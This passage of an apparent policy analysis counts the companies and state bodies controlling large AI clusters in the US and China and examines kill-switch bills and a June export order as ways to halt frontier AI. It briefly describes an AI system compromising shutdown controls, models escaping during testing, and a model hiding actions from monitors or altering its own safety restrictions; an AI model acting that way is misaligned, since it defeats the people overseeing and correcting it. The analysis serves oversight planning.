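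Officials should therefore start by calling the tenant and the chip owners at the same time. A single decision by the tenant covers every site it rents and causes the least disruption. But the tenant's own controls may fail, as OpenAI's did in September, or the AI system may have compromised them. A chip owner can shut down servers with tools that do not depend on the tenant's software. The facility operator is the last resort if the AI system has also affected the chip owner's tools.

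### Counting tenants

Five developers do most of the frontier work in the United States. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of them used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving, including compute rented from others:

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
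| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

These central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The five developers are fairly similar in size, with an effective number of about 4.5, so a halt cannot safely skip any of them. Even the smallest could have completed a run of 10^26 operations in under three days if it had used all its compute for one job in 8-bit format.

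The estimates are good enough to identify the large developers, but not to rank all of them. OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable because the company published its power capacity, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look small. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divide chips between frontier research and other work.

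A halt to frontier development might therefore need decisions from only five companies' managements: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Each could stop its own research without asking the companies that own the buildings or the chips. Halting the same work through the chip owners would mean reaching eight companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta rent from six of them: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. The other two are Meta, which has its own data centers, and the company that owns the chips at Lake Mariner. These are the same eight companies known to have a US site above 100,000 H100e.

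Five is the lowest defensible count. Adding Microsoft and Amazon would raise it to seven. Both have their own model developers, and Epoch AI does not know how much compute those developers use. Each company has enough chips to start a frontier run during a halt, so including both would be a sensible precaution.

A halt by the five labs would also leave most of the world's AI chips running. In May, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20 to 30 percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Even with Google DeepMind and Meta's lab included, about 6 to 10 million H100 equivalents were probably doing other work.

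### Why stopping all large clusters takes more decisions

The table shows the difference at the largest US site of each of the six biggest site owners, and at Lake Mariner. It uses the owners and users that Epoch AI listed in June.

| Site | Chip owner | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic |
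| Prometheus | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Pryor (North) | Google | Google |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack, unconfirmed | Anthropic, G42 |

Five decisions would end the frontier developers' work at all seven sites. Anthropic's decision would affect three sites, and OpenAI's would affect two. But Microsoft would still run its own computing jobs in Atlanta, as would G42 at Lake Mariner and Cursor, a coding-tool company, at Colossus 2.

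Stopping everything at these sites takes at least seven decisions. Officials must reach SpaceXAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google because each runs its own work on its own chips. SpaceXAI can shut down its tenants' work along with its own, so officials don't need to call Cursor separately. Stopping the work at Abilene requires one of OpenAI, Oracle or Crusoe, and stopping it at New Carlisle requires Anthropic or Amazon. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf could stop both users by cutting the power. If TeraWulf refused, officials might need to reach Anthropic and G42 separately.

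Including smaller clusters widens the gap between the numbers of tenants and chip owners. Thousands of businesses may be using a large cloud company's chips at any time, and officials could not call them all. To halt every large cluster, they would have to go through the chip owners. There are at least eight owners for US sites above 100,000 H100e, and probably between 10 and 21 for sites above 30,000. Counting by tenant works only when the halt targets a few known developers.

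The two lists may start to merge as developers take more control of their infrastructure. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus directly from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is more than five times the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI also buys the chips, no separate cloud company will be able to shut down its servers there. OpenAI could stop the site as easily as before, but if it refused, officials would have to turn to the landlord, the utility or the courts.

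## How many companies and state bodies hold the largest clusters in China?

No data center in China is publicly known to hold 100,000 H100e, a size that at least eight owners have reached at US sites. Huawei comes closest, with about 81,000 H100e at a campus in Inner Mongolia, and could pass 100,000 there by the end of 2026. Probably four companies each have around 100,000 H100e or more in total across China: ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Both counts are much less certain than the US ones, because published site estimates cover only about 5 percent of the compute in China.

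### How much compute is in China?

Epoch AI's figure for China, about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, covers only officially sold chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Aqib Zakaria used a wider definition in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis published in 2026 by a newsletter on China and technology, and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of that is capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, which does not belong in a count of compute inside China. The remaining 1.8 million H100e has three sources:

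| Source of the chips | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chip designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |

Huawei supplied about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese chips. Smaller designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, supplied the other 200,000 or so. Epoch AI leaves out the smaller designers' chips, which, together with the smuggled chips, explain most of the gap between the two estimates.

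The Chinese government's total is similar. The National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, measured in 16-bit operations, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026), a story by the state news agency Xinhua. That equals the 16-bit compute of about 1.6 million H100s. The number in H100e should be about the same, because most AI chips gain as much speed from the 8-bit format as the H100 does.

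That is 12 percent below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, but the two figures may be close partly by luck. The official figure may leave out many smuggled chips, which would make it too low. It may also rely on makers' advertised speeds, which would make it too high, because some of those speeds assume a shortcut called sparsity that doubles them.

A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, estimates how much compute China's AI services and training runs need and also arrives at 2.8 million H100e, including compute abroad. This is a weak check because the result depends on Corvino's assumption that 20 percent of all chips are in use at any moment. At 10 percent the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

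The total has since grown. The industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops for the end of June 2026, and the National Development and Reform Commission reported more than 2,450 for the end of July, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Converted in the same way, these figures equal 2.2 to 2.5 million H100e. A 12 percent rise in one month is suspiciously fast, so the two agencies may count differently.

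### Why a 10,000-card cluster can be small

Chinese officials measure clusters in cards, meaning individual AI chips of any kind. By the end of 2025, China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards, according to the National Data Administration. Many chips in Chinese data centers are far slower than an H100, so 10,000 cards can equal far fewer than 10,000 H100s. The table uses ChinaTalk's conversions from cards to H100 equivalents.

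| Chip | H100e in 10,000 cards | Cards needed for 30,000 H100e | Cards needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head, or Nvidia H20 | 1,500 | 200,000 | 670,000 |
| Hygon | 1,700 | 181,000 | 600,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 3,400 | 89,000 | 297,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7,700 | 39,000 | 130,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 25,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export rules, and gave it about 15 percent of an H100's speed. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. US rules keep the newer B200 out of China, so any B200s there were smuggled in.

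A cluster of 10,000 cards therefore falls short of 30,000 H100e whichever of these chips it uses. An owner can pass that threshold only with several times as many cards, or with more than 12,000 smuggled B200s. Most of the 42 clusters are probably well below it. Some may not be real clusters. In March 2025, ChinaTalk described "fake" ones that reach 10,000 cards only on paper.

China's largest announced cluster may fall short of 100,000 H100e too. In July 2026, the server maker Sugon presented the Dawning 8000 at a trade fair. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it the first domestically produced supercluster with 100,000 cards. The system has about 17,000 H100e if its cards are as fast as those Hygon had sold by early 2026, and about 77,000 if they match Huawei's 910C. The presentation does not prove that anyone is running one at full size.

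### Huawei Horinger

The best-documented large site in China is Huawei's campus in Horinger, near the city of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Huawei owns the chips, which are its own Ascend 910B and 910C. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each building from satellite images, which show when the fans on the cooling towers start to turn:

| Date | Change | Site total (H100e) | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
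| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 22, 2026 (expected) | Building 2 running | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| Early 2028 (expected) | Building 6 running | 141,000 | 351 MW |

The December date is an estimate. A local government announcement indicated that Building 2 was complete around September 23, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that installing the servers takes three months. If the estimate is right, China will have its first known site above 100,000 H100e within weeks.

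Horinger may already be above the threshold. Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 percent of the server racks are in use, the reported average for the surrounding development zone. If Huawei has filled all the racks in the three running buildings, the site has about 107,000 H100e. The 76 percent assumption probably also explains why Epoch AI's power figure is lower than Cottier and Bye's, which is up to 286 MW. At 76 percent use, 286 MW becomes 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects once Building 2 is running.

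City statistics suggest that the real number is not much higher. Hohhot has just over 125,000 petaflops of computing power, 96 percent of it for AI, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*. The AI portion is about 121,000 H100e. Huawei's campus would account for two thirds of that, if both figures are from about the same time.

Horinger could complete an 8-bit run of 10^26 operations in about 18 days if its chips worked together as efficiently as Nvidia's. They probably would not, since the buildings are in two separate zones. Zakaria also doubts that Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds. A training halt of a month or more should still include the site.

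### Alibaba Zhangbei

Estimates for Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, have changed far more. In June, Epoch AI estimated its capacity at about 130,000 H100e, which would have made it the only Chinese site above 100,000. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, updated on July 14, lowers the estimate to 32,000 H100e, with 169 MW of IT power.

Epoch AI does not explain the revision, but it very likely changed its assumption about which chip the site uses. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Data Centers* (2026) models the site as 213,211 H20s, or 31,885 H100e. At 169 MW, the earlier estimate of 130,000 H100e allows 1,300 watts for each, about what an H100 needs. That estimate therefore fits a campus full of H100-class chips, which Alibaba could not legally have bought in such numbers.

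The H20 is a sensible guess, since 213,000 of them would be one in seven of all H20s sold in China, a plausible share for one of the country's largest cloud companies. Alibaba also uses T-Head's chips in its data centers (Caixin Global, 2026). ChinaTalk rates those chips at 15 percent of an H100, the same as the H20, so a mixture of the two might not change the result much. But no public source confirms which chips the buildings contain. The latest satellite image is from December 2025, and Epoch AI only assumes that the last three of the six buildings opened in January.

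Measuring Zhangbei in H100e also understates how useful it is for running a finished model. Zakaria considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for this work because it has fast memory. Each H20 holds 96 gigabytes, so 213,000 of them have about as much memory as 1,460 of Nvidia's cabinet-sized GB200 servers. Zhangbei belongs near the top of the list if the halt has to stop copies of a model from running, but it is a medium-sized site for a training halt, needing 45 days for a run of 10^26 operations.

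### What provincial totals rule out

Epoch AI's list is certainly missing some Chinese sites, but official totals limit how many large ones it could be missing. Provincial figures are more helpful here than the national total, which sets only a loose limit because 2.5 million H100e could fill 24 sites of 100,000 or 82 sites of 30,000.

Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, had 284 data centers with a total of 65.51 exaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That is about 66,000 H100e, or an average of 230 per data center, so no site there could have held 100,000 H100e, and at most two could have held 30,000.

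Guizhou in the southwest has far more compute in fewer places. GDN Online reports that by late July 2026 it had 50 key data centers with 176.57 exaflops of compute, almost all for AI. This is roughly 176,000 H100e, enough for one site above 100,000 H100e or five above 30,000. Tencent and Huawei both have large data centers there, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. Guizhou is a likely location for another Chinese site above 30,000 H100e, if one exists.

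### ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu

Nobody has published an estimate of how many AI chips each Chinese company owns. Capital spending is the usual substitute, but ByteDance and Huawei are not publicly listed, so they do not have to disclose theirs as listed companies do.

Reported spending can also mislead because some of it pays for equipment abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, spent 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. All Chinese buyers together spent almost $18 billion on H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban in April 2025. ByteDance can hardly have spent two thirds of that amount in the few months of 2025 before the ban, so much of its money probably went to data centers outside China.

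Legal imports are a better starting point. Epoch AI identifies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent as the main buyers of Nvidia's chips for China. If each bought a quarter of the 460,000 H100e that China has legally imported, each would own about 115,000. The quarter is a guess, but even if the three had bought all of these imports, they would average only 153,000 each.

Purchases of Chinese chips add to this, though by how much is unclear for each company.

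**ByteDance** planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025 (TechNode, 2025). If a chip costs about 200,000 yuan, that would buy 200,000 chips, or about 150,000 H100e if they are 910Cs. This is about a quarter of the 812,000 chips Huawei shipped in 2025 (The Decoder, *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*), so Huawei may not have been able to deliver them all. ByteDance could afford them, as it raised its total 2026 budget for AI infrastructure to 200 billion yuan in May (Zhang, 2026, *ByteDance (字节跳动) Raises 2026 AI Infrastructure Budget to 200 Billion RMB*).

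**Alibaba** has its own chip supplier, T-Head, which had sold about 470,000 chips by early 2026, or 70,000 H100e. Some went to other companies. If Alibaba kept half, it has about 150,000 H100e across all its chips.

**Tencent** bought more from Huawei than from any other Chinese supplier in 2026 and also backs the chipmaker Enflame, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). There is no public figure for how many Chinese chips it has. Of the three companies, it is the least certain to exceed 100,000 H100e.

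**Huawei** sells most of the chips it makes and keeps some for its own cloud business. Epoch AI mentions a second campus, in Wuhu, with a building similar to those at Horinger. Each completed building at Horinger adds between 19,000 and 40,000 H100e. If the Wuhu building is running, Huawei probably has between 100,000 and 120,000 H100e at the two sites.

**Baidu**, which runs China's best-known search engine, is probably smaller. Its chip unit Kunlunxin had sold about 200,000 chips by early 2026, but they amount to only 26,000 H100e, and other companies bought some of them. Baidu also owns Nvidia chips. Its total seems likely to be between 30,000 and 100,000 H100e.

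By these guesses, the first four companies hold at least a quarter of the compute in China. Their share could be well over half, because they may also own many of the Huawei and smuggled chips whose owners outsiders cannot identify. It could therefore take as few as three or four owners, or more than ten, to account for half of the compute in China.

### AI labs and other companies

China's independent AI labs add few large chip owners, and labs that rent their computing capacity add none. Job advertisements that Epoch AI studied show that MiniMax and DeepSeek were hiring people for their own data centers, DeepSeek's in Inner Mongolia, while Moonshot was looking for cloud capacity to rent.

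Corvino estimates that China has about 128,000 H100e of dedicated training hardware, shared among five large technology companies, ten medium-sized labs, five state or military users, and makers of video models and self-driving cars. Split evenly among the first twenty, this would be 6,400 H100e each. The large companies surely have more than the average, so a typical lab probably has a few thousand. Corvino inferred these numbers from rough guesses about how many training runs each group does, so the true values could easily be several times higher. Still, a medium-sized lab would need about five times the average to reach 30,000 H100e.

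Investors in the labs do not add decision-makers either. WireScreen (2026) traced 18.1 percent of the ownership of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, including the national pension fund. These bodies hold their stakes through funds and partnerships and are not themselves listed in the company's share register, so they have no direct way to switch off a cluster.

### Telecom carriers, local governments and supercomputing centers

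The state owns AI chips mainly through three telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, and through computing centers that local governments finance. Each carrier is a separate company with its own management, so each would count as a separate decision-maker if officials had to persuade owners one at a time. Beijing may be able to make this unnecessary.

China Mobile has the biggest announced plans. Its AI data centers have a contracted capacity of more than 7 GW, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Most of this capacity cannot be running AI chips yet, because at Horinger's compute per megawatt, 7 GW would hold 3.3 million H100e, more than the whole country has. But even 1 percent of it would hold more than 30,000 H100e, so China Mobile very probably belongs on a list with a threshold of 30,000.

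Carriers also share sites with technology companies. Quartz (2026) reports that Alibaba and China Telecom opened a data center in Shaoguan, in southern China, in April 2026 with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips. Caixin Global ranks this chip between Nvidia's A800 and H20, so the site has between 1,500 and 3,200 H100e. China Unicom's Sanjiangyuan center uses chips from T-Head, Huawei and Biren, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025). In Shaoguan, either Alibaba or China Telecom may be able to stop the machines. The site is too small to matter for training, but others like it could make it hard to decide which company to call.

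Local-government centers are numerous and mostly small. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, distinguishes between centers for training large models, which need at least 10,000 advanced cards, and small or medium-sized centers, whose hundreds of petaflops are enough for smaller models. A center with 200 petaflops has about 200 H100e, slightly more than one of Nvidia's cabinet-sized servers.

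Many of these centers also have spare capacity. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that computing facilities across China were 71.4 percent utilized at the end of June 2026, but this average includes ordinary computing. CAICT found that use varies widely, especially at centers that local governments or state investment companies built. A half-empty center has little revenue to lose in a halt, so its managers have less reason to resist than CoreWeave's managers do. But until they shut it down, anyone who wants to move a model there can use its idle chips.

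National supercomputing centers add at most a few owners at the 30,000 H100e threshold. The newest major machine, LineShine, is at the center in Shenzhen, which designed and built it with Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center Co. and other partners (Dongarra 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*). A Chinese machine comparable to El Capitan in the United States could exceed the threshold if its chips are good at 8-bit arithmetic, but chips for scientific simulation often are not.

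### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the largest holding that nobody can assign to named owners. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e for the end of 2025, with a wide range. This is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were new, fast models such as the B200. Using Epoch AI's median instead of ChinaTalk's figure raises China's total at that date from 1.8 million to 2 million H100e.

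Epoch AI reached its estimate of smuggled compute in two ways. The first method starts with public allegations of missing or diverted chips, which total almost 300,000 H100e, and corrects for false claims and undetected smuggling. This gives about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000 H100e. The correction for undetected smuggling is the weakest part of the first method, since investigators may have found anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the trade.

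Customs records offer independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of roughly $3 billion would buy roughly 130,000 to 170,000 H100e at the prices in the known smuggling cases.

The known sales suggest many small owners. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 dealers, some of whom sold a few dozen chips a month. One dealer described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another mentioned a single order of 2,000. A Chinese appliance maker bought about 2,400. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted chips to only 56 named universities and research institutes.

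Larger buyers probably also exist. Two cases account for most of the alleged diversion: about 141,000 H100e of servers from the US maker Supermicro, and about 111,000 H100e that appear to be missing from the Malaysian sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Dealers who sell 200 chips at a time would struggle to distribute this many. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, developers in 2025 also planned 39 data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The average is about 2,950 chips per site, but a single campus with half of the chips would be among the largest clusters in China. It is unknown whether the developers got the chips.

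The 660,000 H100e could supply at most 22 owners with 30,000 each, or six with 100,000 each. The real numbers must be much lower, because many of the chips went to small buyers. Zakaria also doubts that smuggled chips work well in large clusters, because Nvidia will not service them.

These chips matter out of proportion to their share of the total. Corvino argues that Chinese developers need their best hardware for training, which means H800s and smuggled Blackwell chips like the B200. A cluster of 12,000 B200s has 30,000 H100e but draws only about 25 MW, so it would look like an ordinary small data center in a satellite image. A training halt in China therefore depends partly on reaching the clusters that outsiders are least likely to find.

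Chinese officials may find the owners of these chips more easily than US officials can. Selling the chips breaks US export rules but is not illegal in China, so the owners have less reason to hide from their own government. A national platform already monitors 1,129 computing facilities, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). No public source shows whether the platform records who owns the chips in those facilities.

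### The count at each threshold

The table gives two counts of Chinese chip owners. The first includes only owners that have a site with a published size estimate. The second is a judgment about total holdings in China in late 2026.

| Minimum size (H100e) | Owners with a known site that large | Probable owners with that much in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0, or 1 if Horinger has full racks | About 4, and at most about 8 |
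| 50,000 | 1: Huawei | 4 to 12 |
| 30,000 | 2: Huawei and Alibaba | 8 to 20 |

At the 100,000 H100e threshold, the four probable owners are ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The upper estimate adds the three state-owned carriers and one unknown owner of smuggled chips. At 30,000, Baidu and the carriers bring the number to eight, and the remaining owners would be supercomputing centers, local-government companies and buyers of smuggled chips. State bodies could therefore make up almost half of the owners at either threshold, or almost none at the higher one, depending on the carriers' unpublished holdings.

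The names of the four largest companies are more reliable than these numbers. Each has cloud customers or popular AI products that need a great deal of compute, and no plausible error in the import figures would remove all four from the list. But if only these four stopped their chips, up to three quarters of the compute in China could keep running. Most of this remaining compute is probably in clusters of a few thousand H100e or less, which matter mainly if the halt has to stop a finished model.

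## Can one government order replace many separate decisions?

No US official has a clear legal power to stop all the large clusters, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would not create one. China's central government could probably order every large owner it knows of to stop. In both countries, an order would reduce the number of parties who must agree to a halt, but just as many would still have to carry it out.

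### Agreeing to a halt and carrying it out

If eight companies own the relevant clusters and nobody can compel them, all eight have to agree to a halt. With a binding order, one official can decide for them, but officials still have to reach all eight, and each company has to shut down the right servers and prove that it did. The table applies this distinction to the counts of chip owners in the two countries.

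| Route | Who must agree | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| US request to owners of sites above 100,000 H100e | At least 8 chip owners | The same companies |
| US order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act | 1 cabinet secretary | 1 developer, and up to 3 cloud companies that also run its models |
| US order under a hypothetical law that covers chip owners | 1 official | At least 8 chip owners |
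| Chinese order to owners with 100,000 H100e in total | The central leadership | About 4 owners, at most about 8 |
| Chinese order to owners with 30,000 H100e in total | The central leadership | 8 to 20 owners, some of them unknown |

An order makes each company more likely to comply, but the halt then depends on an official issuing it. Suppose each of eight companies independently has a 95 percent chance of complying with a request and a 99 percent chance of complying with an order. The chance that all eight comply is 66 percent with a request and 92 percent with an order. If the companies would wait for an order instead of acting on a request, relying on an order is better only if officials have at least a 72 percent chance of issuing it in time. Officials might well hesitate, since there is no agreed threshold for an AI emergency.

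Automation could remove the need for anyone to agree to a halt, at least within one company. Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Such a system would stop only OpenAI's own jobs.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running an AI system, cut off its users or shut it down. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto the order. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*,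 2026).

The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it as a service and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts academic and other non-commercial users.

About five companies would probably qualify at first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly would. Microsoft and Amazon probably would too, because they run other developers' models on their own chips and sell access to them. SpaceXAI and Meta are less certain, because SpaceXAI may not have earned $500 million from its models in 2025, and Meta makes most of its money from advertising, which may not count as AI revenue. Companies that sell products built on other developers' models, such as Cursor, could pass the revenue test as they grow, so the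 number might reach ten.

If SpaceXAI falls below the revenue line, the bill would not cover the owner of the largest known AI data center. The Secretary could correct this, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

The $100 million test is close to a threshold of 10^26 operations. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours, or about 1.7 million chip-days. An 8-bit run of 10^26 operations takes about 1.5 million chip-days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, so the law might cover them only if the department also counts experiments and failed runs. Higher rental prices would bring more models under the law, because the same money would buy fewer operations.

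The bill would cover Google, Microsoft and Amazon because they sell AI services, not because they own chips or data centers. Oracle, CoreWeave and the companies that run the data centers would have no duty to act unless they sold such services on the same scale. If OpenAI refused an order, or its shutdown system failed as it did in September, the Secretary could not use the bill to make Oracle turn off the servers at Abilene.

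### Why the bill would not produce a general halt

The Secretary could act only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, and could then give orders only to the company involved. If a model escaped from one lab, the bill would not let the Secretary stop the other frontier developers as a precaution.

The definition of an incident is otherwise broad. It includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and any case in which a model hides an action from a monitoring system or changes its own safety restrictions without permission. Minor cases of the second kind could be fairly common, so the Secretary might often have grounds to act against a particular company, though the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

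The bill probably would not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI was testing its models at the time. Officials could argue that the test ended when the models escaped. OpenAI could answer that an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others and earns money from. The same argument would exempt a training run whose model nobody has used yet, which is a serious gap for a halt meant to stop training.

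Officials might also learn of an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's own alert about the break-in came on July 19, so a report would have been due on August 3. California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A company that received an order could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and a federal appeals court to review it within 60 days. A request to the Secretary would not suspend the order. The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A large developer could bear this. OpenAI planned to spend about $137 million a day on compute in 2026, so two weeks of defiance would cost it $280 million in fines, about the same as two days of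 compute. The department could impose the fine only after a hearing, so the Attorney General could threaten the company sooner with a lawsuit asking a judge to enforce the order.

According to his office, Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which are free to download, because a developer cannot fix or recall them after release. To stop copies of these models, officials would have to go to the owners of the chips that run them.

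### Other proposals in Congress and California

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a second kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. He tried to advance it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it on September 16 (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). Feldgoise and colleagues also point to a House bill by Representative Kean.

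Members of Congress have also proposed slower measures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, lists Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill, and found no timetable for a vote on either. Hawley also wants a moratorium on data centers before Republicans lose their Senate majority in January, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has a moratorium bill in the House. A moratorium would pause construction, approval or expansion, but chips already installed would keep running.

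None of these bills is likely to pass this year. In September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterm elections as essentially gone. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on September 18 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Executive orders mainly direct state agencies, so Newsom would probably need a new law to impose lasting duties on companies. None of the six largest owners has its biggest site in California, but a state law could still have a large effect because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their head offices there, and their managements could stop work in every state.

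### The June order to Anthropic

The clearest case of a federal order stopping an AI service relied on export law. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to War on the Rocks, the letter required a license to provide Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models everywhere, which Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) describes as a de facto global shutdown.

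The speed of the response in this case is encouraging. One letter got Anthropic to act within hours, even though the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. Commerce could presumably send such a letter to all five frontier developers in one afternoon.

However, the method is a weak way to halt compute, because export rules control who receives a technology and do not limit how many chips may run inside the United States. A developer that could check its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans. A developer that received such a letter in the middle of a training run might have to remove its foreign staff from the project, but its American staff could continue.

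### Objections to a shutdown power

The June order drew criticism because nothing limited when the government could issue one. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described it in the legal publication Lawfare as a "standardless" letter that rested on disputed technical facts and personal conflicts. Officials could use a similar order against a company they dislike, and a company that suspects this motive is less likely to comply quickly in a real emergency.

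The kill-switch bills have not settled the matter. Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), also in Lawfare, that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill specifies who would give the order. It also requires a report to Congress after each order and allows an appeal, neither of which appears to have been part of the June letter. But the bill is vague about when an order would be justified, because its definition of an incident covers both ten deaths and a model that hides a trivial action.

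An opinion piece in CyberScoop also argues that the kill switch in the bills would add a point of failure to systems that banks, power grids and water supplies depend on, and that foreign governments would avoid American AI if Washington could have it turned off. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title.

The point about foreign customers is hard to answer, because the June order has already shown them that Washington can do this. The security objection is weaker, because OpenAI has already built a central switch though no law required it, and under Lieu and Moran's bill the company would keep control of its switch and receive orders from officials. The bill also directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether essential services could move to a backup system or an older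 model. An essential service without a backup would be exposed to ordinary outages anyway.

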